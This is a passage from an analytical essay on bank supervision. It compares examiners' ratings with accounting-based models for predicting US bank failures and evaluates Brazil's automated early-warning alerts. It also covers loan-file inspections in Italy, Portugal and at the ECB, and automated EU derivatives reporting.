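The results for bad loans are more informative, and they are unfavorable to the examiners. Ratings tougher than the model predicted had no detectable effect on the share of bad loans a year later. More lenient ratings preceded a rise of 0.1 percentage points, from an average of 1.3%. Beyhaghi and colleagues take this to mean that leniency lets risk build up, but the same pattern would appear if the model had simply been right to predict a worse rating. The result for tough ratings is also hard to interpret, because a company might have responded by writing off its bad loans, which removes them from the count.

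A more direct test would count the failures among companies that examiners rated worse than predicted. Beyhaghi and colleagues do not run this test, but research on bank failures comes close.

### Who sees a failure coming

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) studied more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023, a period in which about 550 of some 10,000 banks failed. Examiners had identified most of the failing banks by the last year before failure, when 70% had a rating of 5, 17% had a 4, and only 7% had a 1 or a 2. Of the banks with a 5, 30% failed within the next three years, compared with 6% of those with a 4 and almost none with a 1 or a 2.

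Correia and colleagues also repeated the comparison between examiners' ratings and a model based on banks' financial accounts. Their model used a bank's income, its reliance on time deposits (a relatively expensive source of funding), and its loan growth over three years. They scored each method by how often it ranked a bank that later failed as riskier than one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The figures below come from predictions that used only data available at the time.

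| When the bank failed | Examiners' ratings | Reported accounts | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 0.960 | 0.936 | 0.957 |
| In two to three years | 0.762 | 0.832 | 0.858 |
| In four to five years | 0.656 | 0.778 | 0.790 |

Ratings are slightly better than accounts within a year of failure and clearly worse further ahead.

Even a score of 0.96 leaves many false alarms because bank failures are rare. In any quarter, about 29 banks in 10,000 are within a year of failing. A cut-off on the ratings that catches nearly 90% of them also flags about 5% of the other banks. That gives about 26 correct flags and 500 wrong ones. With a much stricter cut-off that catches only a tenth of the failures, 28% of the flags from ratings and 30% of those from accounts were right. When Correia and colleagues combined ratings and accounts, 50% of the flags were right. I think this is better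 evidence that examiners add something than the gaps between ratings and a model, because the combination was tested on actual failures.

The one-year result is less impressive than it looks. Tomy points out that simple accounting ratios could already predict bankruptcy over short horizons in the 1960s, and that an examiner might give a rating of 5 only once the failure is obvious to everyone. Supervisors also largely decide when a bank closes, so a rating of 5 is partly a forecast of their own actions. Of 557 commercial bank failures since 2000, all but 28 happened on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers for closing banks.

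Over longer horizons, examiners seem to give too little weight to rapid growth. Banks whose lending had grown fastest over three years were the most likely to fail in the next five, but their ratings were only slightly worse than other banks'. Few banks had poor ratings during the lending boom between 2000 and 2007. Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors may neglect the risk, or may find it costly and politically difficult to restrain a bank that looks strong. Scoring a bank with a model avoids that difficulty, but somebody would still have to act on the score.

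Weak accounts have long preceded bank failures. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) assembles the balance sheets of about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. The typical failing bank grew fast, then made losses and relied increasingly on expensive funding. On the same scale as the table, a model using simple accounting figures scored 0.86 when forecasting failure one year ahead in the period before federal deposit insurance, and between 0.90 and 0.95 in the modern period. Longer forecasts are harder. The FDIC's history of the 1980s crises examines why supervisors struggled to anticipate failures many years ahead despite having computerized off-site systems.

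### Accounts that examiners have corrected

These results may not justify replacing examiners' visits with the model, because examiners help to produce the accounts that the model uses.

In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia and colleagues tracked how often banks revised accounts they had already filed. Revisions to profit or equity jumped in the month of an examination and the month after. Among banks within a year of failure, 30% lowered their reported equity in the quarter after an examination, and about 3% raised it. Equity at the typical failing bank fell by about 9 percentage points of assets over its last five years, and about 4 of those points came through revisions.

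Banks might have been planning these corrections anyway. To check, Correia and colleagues compared federal and state examinations at state-chartered banks, many of which the two sets of examiners take turns examining. Federal examiners are usually stricter, and their examinations led to more revisions.

The same rotation created a natural experiment during the financial crisis. Some banks happened to be due a federal examination soon after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, while similar banks were due a state one. The banks that got stricter supervision recognized more losses, reported less equity and paid smaller dividends. They were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4%, and supervisors closed them about a year sooner. Their failures cost the insurance fund less, but these banks also lent less during the crisis. Tomy notes that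 the results show strictness has effects, but not how much strictness is best.

If a model scored two of these banks that started out alike, it would rank the one with the strict examiner as riskier. That bank has admitted its losses, so its accounts look weaker, although it has probably kept more real capital by paying smaller dividends. If supervisors withdrew examiners from both banks, both sets of accounts would look healthier and the model's scores would improve. The headline capital ratios of the Texas thrifts similarly looked healthier after their supervisors left.

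Rules that depend on reported capital already have this weakness. American law calls a bank critically undercapitalized when its tangible equity falls to 2% of assets, which triggers preparations to close it. Correia and colleagues found that some banks reported equity just above 2% and dropped below it only when they revised their accounts. Only 21% of failing banks were in this lowest category on their reported figures in the last year before failure, and 58% were in the last quarter.

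One result, however, suggests that a model could work without the corrections. When Correia and colleagues ran a version of the model on the accounts as banks first filed them, without later revisions, its one-year score fell only from 0.933 to 0.929. But banks prepare even these first filings knowing that an examiner will come, and the filings already reflect losses that an examiner uncovered the year before. Correia and colleagues warn that the accounts could deteriorate under lighter supervision, making the model less accurate. The older data don't resolve this, because national banks also had federal examiners before deposit insurance. An authority relying on a model would probably still have to examine some banks at random to find out how far the accounts had drifted from the loan files.

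### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, was a rare case of a bank failing after a satisfactory rating, which Correia and colleagues report as a 2. The bank took deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most deposits were above the insured limit, and when the bank announced losses, customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

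The Federal Reserve's review, which Vice Chair Michael Barr led and published in April 2023, found that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and that when they did identify serious problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had noted weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They were planning to downgrade its rating for that risk when it collapsed.

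A model like the ones above might not have done better. The bank's fast growth would have counted against it, but it was profitable and used few time deposits, and accounting rules let it leave most of its bond losses out of reported profit and capital. A check designed for interest-rate risk could have compared the bank's disclosed bond losses with its capital, but the alert would have gone to people who had already noticed the problem.

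Examiners acted earlier on the bank's management. In the summer of 2022 they judged its parent company's governance and controls deficient. The bonds the bank held had lost value by then, but its reported profit and capital still looked healthy, so it is debatable whether a poor management grade would have passed the "material financial risk" test in the FFIEC's 2026 proposal.

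## Brazil's automated early-warning system for banks

The American studies compare how well examiners and models predict trouble, but they don't track what happens to a bank after a supervisor acts on a software alert. Brazil's central bank has used such alerts since the end of 2010, and its records show how banks' accounts and lending changed after supervisors contacted them.

### From the monthly accounts to an email

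Brazil's central bank supervises banks and other lenders, which must send it their accounts every month or quarter. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, describe what happens to those accounts. They had access to the confidential records, and Van Doornik works at the central bank.

The software first runs validation rules and consistency tests on the data. Then it makes three comparisons. The central bank keeps the exact procedures secret, so the examples here are hypothetical ones that Degryse and colleagues give:

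- It compares an institution with its own past. A bank could trigger an alert if its capital had fallen sharply over a few months, even if it still had more than the legal minimum.
- It compares the institution with its peers. An alert could follow if its profits fell relative to those of similar lenders in the same region.
- It compares parts of the report with each other. An alert could follow if the deposits at a bank's branches didn't add up to the total that the parent bank reported.

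Analysts in a monitoring department receive the alert, research the concern and write it up. They send it to one of three supervisory departments: one for banks, one for cooperatives and non-bank lenders, and one for conduct. The team there asks the institution for more information and decides what to do. It may only exchange emails, or it may visit. The median institution took 25 days to resolve the issue, but the average was about 50 days because a few cases took much longer.

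The central bank doesn't announce these contacts, which carry no fine and no explicit demand to raise capital. Degryse and colleagues compare them to the lower-level findings that the Federal Reserve expects a bank to fix in the normal course of business.

Examiners still inspect each institution on site every one to three years, depending on its importance to the financial system, so the software supplements their inspections. It leads to action fairly rarely. Among 1,285 institutions that lend to companies, supervisors acted on alerts about 240 times between 2010 and 2022, or roughly 20 times a year, whereas inspecting each institution at least once every three years would require more than 400 visits a year.

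### What the banks did next

Those 240 or so interventions involved 204 institutions, 174 of which had only one. Degryse and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare the 204 with institutions that supervisors had never contacted or had not yet contacted. They followed each affected institution for two years after its first intervention, then dropped it from the sample.

After an intervention, reported non-performing loans rose by 0.8 percentage points as a share of assets, an increase of about 20% from the average of 4%. Provisions also rose by about 20%. The rise appeared almost at once and faded after 15 to 18 months. Banks may have written off the bad loans or gone back to their old habits, but the estimates can't distinguish between these explanations.

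Degryse and colleagues found no clear effect on capital or total lending. They describe the effect on profits as small, but it was 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points of assets in two of their robustness checks, compared with an average return of 3%. The second check compares affected institutions only with ones that supervisors contacted more than two years later. In that check, the rise in bad loans is almost unchanged and provisions against risky loans still increase, but the effect on total provisions disappears. The evidence is therefore stronger for bad loans than for provisions.

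Affected banks lent no less overall, but they cut credit to companies that were behind on their payments. Degryse and colleagues measured this using Brazil's credit register, which covers nearly all company loans above 5,000 reais, to compare what different banks did with the same company in the same quarter. They summarise the cut as about 5%, but their individual estimates run from 2.1% to 4.4%, and the one with the most adjustments is 2.6%. The banks also raised interest rates for these companies by about a tenth (for example, from 30% a year to about 33%) and shortened their loans by around 15%. They did not ask for more collateral.

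We would expect this if some banks had been keeping doubtful borrowers afloat with new loans. The companies that lost credit could not fully replace it elsewhere. Among companies behind on their payments, those that relied one standard deviation more on affected banks had about 1% fewer employees and 1% less revenue, though the revenue figure is only weakly significant. Companies that paid on time saw no clear effect. On-site inspections in Italy and Portugal, where examiners went through individual loans, led to much larger cuts in lending to weak companies.

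### Did the supervisors cause it?

An early-warning system that works should flag banks whose loans are about to go bad. Bad loans would then rise at those banks even if supervisors never contacted them, so the study's estimate of their effect would include increases the supervisors did not cause.

Degryse and colleagues also tested for other problems. Affected and unaffected banks had followed similar paths in the nine months before an intervention. Because affected institutions were typically about three times as large, they also matched each affected bank to a similar unaffected one, and the results held. When they assigned each intervention a random earlier date, the effect disappeared. None of these tests rules out a good forecast as the explanation, though, because a good forecast picks out banks that look healthy now and will look worse soon.

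A better comparison would use banks that triggered an alert but that supervisors left alone. Peia suggests this in a discussion of the study, also titled *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, but the study does not include such a comparison.

The lending results are evidence against the idea that the software merely predicted the rise. After an intervention, banks moved their credit ratings of late-paying companies closer to the ratings that other banks gave the same companies. If those companies had just got worse, every bank lending to them would have seen it. It seems more likely that the affected banks had been rating them too generously and stopped.

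### The sense of being watched

Very few of the interventions concerned lending, and the rise in bad loans was almost as large when Degryse and colleagues left those few out. So a bank might get a question about another part of its accounts and respond by reclassifying its loans.

Their explanation is that the contact changes what a bank thinks its supervisor can find out. A bank that hides a bad loan is betting that nobody will notice. If the central bank asks about a discrepancy the bank thought was invisible, hiding other problems looks riskier too. Supervisors call this moral suasion, which means changing a bank's behaviour without imposing a penalty. Tax economists use a similar idea of deterrence, in which people comply because they expect to be caught if they don't.

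If this explanation is right, some interventions should work better than others. Degryse and colleagues split the interventions in three ways and estimated the rise in bad loans for each group. The ranges below are approximate and based on their standard errors.

| Type of intervention | Rise in bad loans, in percentage points of assets | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bank had broken a rule | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
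| Bank's reports were inconsistent | 0.2 | −0.6 to 1.0 |
| Experienced supervisory team | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| Less experienced team | 0.0 | −0.8 to 0.8 |
| Bank in a city without a central bank office | 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.4 |
| Bank in a city with an office | 0.4 | −1.8 to 2.6 |

The result for experienced teams fits the theory, since experienced supervisors should be better at explaining a concern and getting the bank to act on it. It also counts against the idea that the software was only forecasting, because a forecast should come true just as often whoever handles the case, unless the central bank gave its most experienced teams the worst banks.

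Distant banks presumably felt safer from discovery before an alert, so it should have surprised them more. Supervisors also seem to have less information about distant banks, as they did in the United States, and software that checks every bank's accounts could provide some of the missing information. But the Brazilian estimate for nearby banks is so imprecise that the true effect could be much larger than the one estimated for distant banks. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, and the study tests each group against zero rather than against the other group, so all three patterns are suggestive at best.

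After supervisors intervened at one bank, banks they had not contacted in the same municipality also reported 12% more bad loans and 10% more provisions over the next two years. Degryse and colleagues interpret this as deterrence spreading by word of mouth. They cite research on television licence inspections, which also affected neighbouring households because people talked to each other.

A local slump could produce the same result. If a town's largest employer closes, every bank there will have more bad loans, and one of them may also trigger an alert. The analysis of neighbouring banks adjusts for national changes over time but not for changes in each municipality. Peia also questions whether banks are responding to their supervisor or to their customers, since depositors and borrowers might hear about a confidential contact if other banks can. Degryse and colleagues partly answer this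 with the finding that banks that had issued subordinated debt did not respond more strongly. Holders of this debt lose money early if the bank fails, so they have reason to watch it closely.

### Broken rules or early risks

Degryse and colleagues present their results as support for risk-based supervision, in which authorities look for dangers before a bank breaks any rule. The older approach, compliance-based supervision, penalises breaches after they happen. In a summary for policymakers, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik say the software detects emerging risks even when a bank has not formally breached a rule.

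But their results don't fit this claim well. Confidentiality rules kept them from reporting each kind of concern in the central bank's records separately, so they sorted the 20 kinds into two groups. About 60% of the concerns were about breaking a regulation, and only these had a statistically significant effect on bad loans and provisions. The others were about inconsistent reports. Neither group isolates the case risk-based supervision is meant for, a bank that follows every rule and reports honestly but is heading for trouble.

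They argue that a bank learns more about what its supervisor wants when the concern is about a breach. A simpler explanation is that a supervisor who has found a breach has leverage. The contact itself carries no penalty, but the bank knows that one could follow. In that case the Brazilian system may work mostly as a fast way of enforcing existing rules, which would still be useful.

The weak result for inconsistent reports is relevant to how much checking can be done without people. Software alone can find a total that doesn't add up, and the bank can correct the total without reconsidering any of its loans.

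### Missed problems and ignored alerts

Supervisors intervened at 204 of the 1,285 institutions. We don't know how many of the other 1,081 had problems that the software failed to flag, because the study doesn't compare the alerts with later bank failures or with what examiners found on their scheduled visits. Nothing in the study rules out the possibility that the software misses a large share of problems.

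The number of false positives is also unknown, because the study covers only the alerts that supervisors acted on. Analysts may have dismissed anywhere from a few to thousands of others.

Peia notes that few banks had a second intervention, and suggests that either the first may have had a lasting effect or the banks may have learned what sets off an alert. Learning to avoid alerts would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people use it to control behaviour. Banks learn something from every contact about which figures the central bank is watching. To distinguish the two explanations, Peia suggests checking whether the contacted banks did better in later inspections and stress tests and got fewer penalties. Banks that had cleaned up should show these improvements, while banks that had only learned to avoid alerts would do no better than before.

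Scheduled inspections also make the results harder to interpret, because most affected banks would have had one within the two years that the study follows them. Unaffected banks had them as well, so routine visits alone wouldn't create a difference, but an alert could have led examiners to come sooner or look harder. Peia asks how much the alerts and inspections overlap, and the study does not separate them.

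The study also can't show how well the system would work without people, because analysts and a supervisory team handled every case. The closest evidence comes from banks with less experienced supervisory teams. They got an alert and a supervisor, but the estimated average effect on their reported loans was roughly zero. If banks respond because they expect someone capable to follow up, the software would probably lose much of its effect once they learned that nobody did.

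### Banco Master

The case of Banco Master showed the limits of persuasion soon after the study period. Master, a small Brazilian bank, grew by offering unusually high interest on deposits. The central bank sent the group 31 letters between 2022 and 2024, according to Correio Braziliense's *Com Campos Neto, BC fez 31 alertas ao Master* (2026), which draws on an internal supervision report. It told Master to adjust its provisions, add capital and improve its management, and many of the letters concerned the bank's repeated failure to keep the required reserves at the central bank. The newspaper does not link the letters to the automated system.

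Meanwhile, in 2024 the central bank let Master buy three other institutions with 26 billion reais in assets, according to a federal audit reported in bne IntelliNews' *Brazil bank deals raise oversight questions* (2026). The central bank approved one of the purchases shortly after its own supervision department had ordered corrective measures. It later said it had hoped for a market solution, which would cost society less than closing the group by force.

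The central bank began closing the Master group in November 2025. By then its supervisors had found signs of crime, including the sale of nonexistent loans to a state-owned bank. Master held 0.57% of the banking system's assets, and its collapse cost the deposit guarantee fund 51.8 billion reais, about $9.3 billion, according to The Rio Times.

The median bank in the study settled its issue in 25 days, whereas Master received letters for three years. Moral suasion probably works on banks that expect to stay in business and want a decent relationship with their supervisor. A bank that needs new deposits to repay old ones has little to gain from being frank. The Rio Times (2026) reports that in March 2026 federal police arrested two former senior central bank officials on suspicion of leaking supervisory information to Master's owner. Deterrence depends on banks not knowing what their supervisors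 know, so such leaks would have weakened its effect on Master.

The Banco Central do Brasil maintains that its governance worked properly. Its annual report, *Relatório Integrado do Banco Central 2025* (2026), also describes a rule, in force since January 2026, that requires institutions to have a policy for the quality of the data they send and gives their boards and managers duties under it. The rule addresses the system's dependence on data that the banks produce themselves.

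Finding enough people to act on the alerts is a separate problem. According to the annual report, a wave of cyberattacks in 2025 forced the central bank to move many supervisors to emergency work. In July, the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026) judged that Brazil's banks had enough capital and cash but recommended expanding supervisory capacity. The Brasilians (2026) reports that the fund's detailed assessment cites staff shortages at the supervisory agencies.

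## What inspectors found on site in Italy, Portugal and the euro area

Brazil's alerts are based on the accounts banks file, and a bank can keep a failing borrower out of its bad-loan figures by lending it more money. Inspectors who read the loan files are more likely to notice. Researchers have measured what happened after such inspections in Italy, in Portugal and at large banks across the euro area.

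### Why banks lend to borrowers who can't repay

Suppose a bank has €100 million of loans and €8.5 million of capital, and the rules require at least €8 million. A hotel that owes the bank €2 million can't pay this year's interest of €100,000. If the bank admits this and expects to recover half the loan, it has to set aside €1 million. Its capital falls to €7.5 million, and it must raise money from shareholders or cut its lending. If it lends the hotel another €100,000 instead, the hotel pays the interest, the bank books the payment as income, and its capital rises to €8.6 million.

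The hotel's loan, like the builder's loan described earlier, isn't late and would pass the validation rules. The bank's capital ratio has improved slightly, and its total lending has grown by only 0.1%, too little to trigger a fast-growth alert. The bank can do the same next year, when the hotel will owe more and be in a weaker position.

Economists call this evergreening, and they call the firms that survive on it zombie firms. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons why banks do it. A bank may expect the firm to find money elsewhere later, or it may want to protect a valuable relationship or other customers who trade with the firm. It may also want to avoid reporting a loss, especially if it has little spare capital. Tougher capital rules can therefore backfire. The paper cites research by Blattner and colleagues, who found that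 stricter requirements in Portugal did not curb zombie lending because they gave banks more reason to hide losses.

Software can check whether a payment is more than 90 days late, but it takes judgement to decide whether a borrower who is still paying is unlikely to repay in full, and the bank makes that judgement first.

### Surprise inspections in Italy

The Bank of Italy inspects small mutual banks without warning. These banks must lend almost entirely in their own area, mostly to small and medium-sized firms. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) covers the inspections of 2010 to 2017. Three of the four researchers worked at the Bank of Italy and had access to its confidential records.

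Each year the Bank of Italy sets aside the banks that pass its standard tests. That leaves about 143 eligible banks, which on average have more bad loans and less capital than the 148 or so it sets aside. A computer program then ranks the eligible banks using reported data, the time since the last inspection, the bank's organisation and its location. The Bank of Italy spreads inspections across five regions and works down the rankings until it runs out of inspectors. On average it inspected 77 banks a year and did not inspect the other 66 eligible banks.

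Passalacqua and colleagues argue that selection for inspection within the eligible group was as good as random, because a bank's place in the ranking was only weakly related to its health. They could not see the secret ranking formula, and they had rankings only for banks that were later inspected. The Bank of Italy also added about seven banks a year by hand, for instance after a tip from a whistleblower. But inspected and uninspected banks looked alike beforehand on everything the researchers checked except profitability, and the results held when they used only inspected banks, comparing those inspected earlier in the year with those inspected later.

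A typical team had five inspectors, three from Rome and two from the local office, and the leader could not be local. This mix gave the team knowledge of local firms while limiting the risk that inspectors would be too friendly with the bank. Inspectors could read a firm's original loan application, the approval documents, the collateral records, and the firm's correspondence with the bank, none of which banks include in their regular reports.

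After an inspection, a bank's stock of bad loans (loans to borrowers who are insolvent or close to it) rose by 3.6% relative to eligible banks that weren't inspected, and provisions against those loans rose by 3.8%. Nearly all the increase in bad loans came in the first quarter, which fits with inspectors finding misclassified loans. Passalacqua and colleagues also report a much larger figure, 12% of the stock of bad loans, by adding up the same gap over four quarters. But the stock jumped once and then stayed higher, so this seems to count the same loans four times.

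Many Italian firms borrow from several banks, so the researchers could check how other lenders classified the same borrowers. Before the inspections, the official credit register showed no problem loans at any of the firms that inspectors later marked down. In 98% of cases, an uninspected bank lending to one of these firms did not reclassify its own loan in the year after the markdown, so it is hard to find such borrowers by comparing banks' reports.

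The other banks might have been hiding the problem too, or the firm might have kept paying one lender while it failed to pay another. The inspectors might also have been too harsh. We could check this by seeing whether the marked-down firms later went bankrupt at a high rate. Firms like these did become more likely to close, but some may have failed because they lost their credit.

Inspected banks cut total lending by about 2.5%, and lending took seven quarters to recover. The cut fell on the firms that inspectors had marked down. Their credit from inspected banks fell by about 66% compared with their credit from uninspected ones, while credit to other firms grew by 3.4%. The size of that fall isn't surprising, because we should expect a bank to stop lending to a firm it has classified as insolvent. The shift toward stronger firms is better evidence, because it also appeared when Passalacqua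 and colleagues used other measures of firm quality, such as productivity. Inspected banks also took on more new borrowers, whose average risk score was about 5% better than that of new borrowers before the inspection.

After inspections, board members also left, banks hired more staff for internal control, and equity rose by about 1.3% relative to uninspected banks. In provinces where inspected banks did more of the lending, employment fell at first as weak firms closed, but rose after two years.

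These results apply only to banks that had already failed the first screen. The researchers dropped the other 148 from their analysis, so we don't know how many bad loans inspectors would have found at banks whose figures looked good.

### Portugal's one-off inspections

After Portugal accepted an international rescue loan in 2011, its central bank, the Banco de Portugal, ran special inspections of the eight largest banking groups, which held about 80% of the banking system's assets. Bonfim and colleagues studied two rounds of these inspections. The first, in the second half of 2012, covered loans to construction and property companies and some related businesses. The second, in mid-2013, covered nearly all corporate lending.

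Supervisors and outside auditors read the files one loan at a time. They chose most of the borrowers at random and added others by hand, such as very large ones. They could question loan officers and contact or visit borrowers. They did not tell banks to stop lending to anyone. They estimated how far each bank had understated its losses on the sampled loans, extended that estimate to the whole portfolio, and made the bank set aside the difference. This came to €861 million in the first round and €1.1 billion in the second, a little over 2% of the loans they had checked.

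Bonfim and colleagues then looked at new lending to zombie firms, which they defined as firms whose debts exceeded their assets. They compared lending to the same firm by inspected and uninspected banks, and lending by the same bank to zombies and healthier firms, before and after the inspections. After the 2013 round, inspected banks became 3.7 percentage points less likely to lend more to a zombie in a given quarter, a relative drop of 20% from the usual rate of about 18%.

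The eight inspected banks were much bigger than the others, which makes the comparison less reliable. When Bonfim and colleagues compared only the four smallest inspected banks with the four largest uninspected ones, the drop was larger, nearly 5 points. Other definitions of a zombie gave drops of 1.8 to 3.2 points. Zombies also became one to two points more likely to default on loans from an inspected bank within a year, as we would expect if new loans had been hiding defaults. These estimates are only weakly significant.

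Banks began to cut back as soon as the inspections started. Bonfim and colleagues think this shows that the banks already knew they were overstating the quality of their loans.

The first round made it possible to test why the banks changed. If they feared further inspections, they should have become stricter with all their zombie borrowers. If they were only responding to losses they had been forced to report, they should have changed only in the sectors that were inspected. After the 2012 round, inspected banks became 4.4 percentage points less likely to refinance zombies in construction and property. Bonfim and colleagues found no significant change in hotels and restaurants, their uninspected comparison. They conclude that the forced losses drove the result, and that supervisors have to inspect every sector if they want banks to change everywhere.

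This conclusion is less secure than it looks. The estimate for hotels and restaurants has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so a modest drop is possible. The comparison sector also had some inspections, because the 2012 round included some tourism companies. The "after" period for this test was all of 2013, and the second round reached hotels and restaurants that year. If inspections reduce zombie lending in every sector they cover, some drop should have appeared there by the end of 2013.

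The Portuguese result also conflicts with the Brazilian one, since Degryse and colleagues found that a query about almost anything led banks to report more bad loans. Both could be right, because the Brazilian study measured reported bad loans and the Portuguese study measured new lending to failing firms. Portugal's largest banks may also have assumed, during a rescue programme, that more inspections were coming whatever they did.

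### Inspections and desk reviews compared

The Italian and Portuguese studies compare inspections with no inspection, so they don't show whether supervisors could have got similar results without going on site. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, published a comparison in June that comes closer (ECB 2026). In 2021 and 2022 the ECB was worried about loans on offices, shops and other commercial property. It sent inspectors to 22 banks and ran what it calls a targeted review of 15 others from its own offices. The paper, *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*, by Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, compares both groups with 44 large banks that had neither, from 2020 to 2024.

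They measured the coverage ratio, which is a bank's provisions on its commercial property loans divided by its non-performing commercial property loans. A bank with €100 million of these non-performing loans and €60 million set aside has a ratio of 60%. A higher ratio means the bank is better prepared for losses.

| | On-site inspection | Desk review |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 22 | 15 |
| Average effect on the coverage ratio | +12 points | +3.5 points, not significant |
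| Largest effect | about +20 points, after six quarters | about +12 points, after two quarters |
| How long it lasted | at least eight quarters | two quarters |
| Corrective measures per bank | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| Share of measures rated high or very high severity | 60% | 28% |

The gains are relative to the comparison banks, whose coverage ratios fell as property prices dropped. Inspected banks mostly kept theirs stable, so much of the effect came from avoiding a decline. The ratio may also understate what inspectors achieved, because when they make a bank reclassify a loan as non-performing, the bad-loan total rises and the ratio falls unless the bank also sets aside enough money.

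Jo and colleagues warn that the ECB chose the banks partly because of their risks, not at random, and that the researchers could adjust only for differences that they could measure or that stayed constant over time. They describe their results as "robust conditional associations rather than definitive causal effects". The groups were also small. Six quarters after the desk reviews, the plausible range for their effect ran from about −27 to +20 points, so we can't rule out that some of the effect lasted.

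The table also shows that inspected banks received more than twice as many corrective measures as banks that had desk reviews, and more severe ones. A third of the measures after desk reviews were about governance, strategy or policy, which affect provisions only indirectly. Desk reviews might have had longer-lasting effects, even without a site visit, if they had ended with the same binding orders. Supervisors may, however, need to see the files before they can justify such orders.

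Supervisors carried out the desk reviews by examining each bank's practices and comparing them with those of other banks. The study therefore doesn't directly measure how an automated check would have performed. Software that only had the banks' regular reports would have had less information than these supervisors, so I would expect it to do worse on its own. This would fit with the American finding that examiners working on site departed more from a model's predictions.

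### The cost of sending people

Inspections take a lot of staff time. The Italian inspections of small local banks lasted 66 days on average, and the longest took 142. Banks inspected more than once went an average of 1,360 days (nearly four years) between inspections. At large euro-area banks, an inspection typically lasts up to three months. The ECB launched 165 inspections across all subjects in 2024, according to PwC Legal.

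The two rounds of inspections in Portugal used 58 central bank staff and 289 outside auditors, who spent 153,000 hours reviewing about 5,000 borrowers, or roughly 30 hours per borrower. Bonfim and colleagues put the cost at around €10 million, not counting the time of the banks' own staff. That looks low next to the almost €2 billion of missing provisions the inspectors found, but the loans were already bad, and the gain came from banks admitting it sooner and lending less to firms that couldn't repay.

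Supervisors struggle to staff on-site inspections. *A comparative review of worldwide on-site banking supervision trends* (Santoni, Rapalino and Nesti, 2025) discusses an IMF study of 60 assessments of national supervisors, which identified on-site inspection as the second-largest weakness among supervisory techniques in advanced economies. The problems included limited resources and infrequent inspections of smaller banks. Santoni runs an inspections section at the ECB and so has an interest in this finding, but the assessments came from outside the ECB. Santoni notes in *The Limits of Supervising at a Distance* (2026) that the weakness has persisted even as supervisors have relied more on technology. The ECB is changing its own inspections as part of a project to simplify supervision, which it planned to implement in 2026 (ECB, 2025).

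Unlike Italy's mutual banks, which were inspected by surprise, large banks also get notice from the ECB before inspectors arrive. Some start fixing problems right after the opening meeting. These early fixes can be useful, but notice also gives a bank time to tidy up. Passalacqua and colleagues cite research finding that banks moved into safer investments before stress tests, whose dates they know well in advance, and moved back afterwards.

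Some of the work of finding zombie firms doesn't need a visit. Bonfim and colleagues identified them without opening loan files, by matching company accounts with the Banco de Portugal's credit register. Software could do this for every bank every quarter, though it would wrongly flag some young firms that have borrowed heavily to grow. But the central bank already had the register before the inspections, and banks kept refinancing zombie firms until someone made them report the losses.

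## Automated regulatory reporting in Britain, the European Union and Australia

Supervisors often work with worse data than Portugal's credit register, and a faulty report can look exactly like a sound one. Software now does much of the producing and checking of reports, though people still do some of it by hand. In Central Banking's *Data automation at 'moderate' level in most supervisors*, 16 of the 33 authorities surveyed in 2025 rated the automation of their own data collection three out of five.

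### One trade on its way to the supervisor

Suppose a Dutch bank agrees a swap with a Spanish hotel chain. The chain will pay a fixed rate of interest on €50 million and receive a variable rate. Under EMIR, the EU's derivatives law, a report of the swap has to reach a trade repository, a company that collects these reports for the authorities, by the end of the next business day. The hotel chain is large enough to file its own report, so the repository should receive two.

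The bank's trader enters the swap in the trading system. If the trader types €5 million by mistake, the wrong figure will go into everything that follows.

Overnight, a program uses product codes to extract the trades that the bank has to report. If the bank introduces a new code and nobody adds it to the program's list, the program skips the swap. This fault is especially hard to notice because validation rules can't test a report that never arrives. The software JPMorgan used to monitor its own trading had a similar gap, because it did not receive all the data it needed.

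Another program then formats the report. It looks up the hotel chain's identification code, converts the time of the trade to a standard time zone, and writes everything into a standard message. An out-of-date lookup table would attach the swap to the wrong company. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's securities regulators, described similar faults in reports of share trades in its *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026). Some pairs of reports gave times about an hour apart, which suggests one firm's clock was wrong. Others had trade numbers that didn't match because one firm's software had removed the leading zeros.

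The repository's validation rules reject reports with blank fields or badly formatted entries. According to ESMA's *2024 Report on quality and use of data* (2025), repositories rejected about 20% of derivatives reports when a new format came in during 2024, and between 1% and 2.5% by February 2025. By then firms had learned to fill in the form, but the faulty report still passes because €5 million is a valid number.

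Next the repository looks for the other side's report of the same trade (pairing) and compares the details of the two reports (matching). Matching could reveal the mistake, because the hotel chain will have reported €50 million. It can't help if the bank reports for both sides, as EU law already requires when the customer is a smaller non-financial company.

Finally, the authority loads the reports into its database and adds them up. Even accurate reports can produce misleading totals. If an analyst's query leaves out swaps with no current valuation, for example, the bank will seem to have less at risk than it does. Some data is also old by the time supervisors see it. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, cites a Bank of England report which found that large sets of quarterly data reached British supervisors six weeks late.

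### Britain's attempt to write reporting rules as code

Each bank has to read the reporting rules and write its own software to follow them, so two banks can report the same loan differently without either making an obvious mistake. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, tried to solve this by publishing the rules as code that every bank could run.

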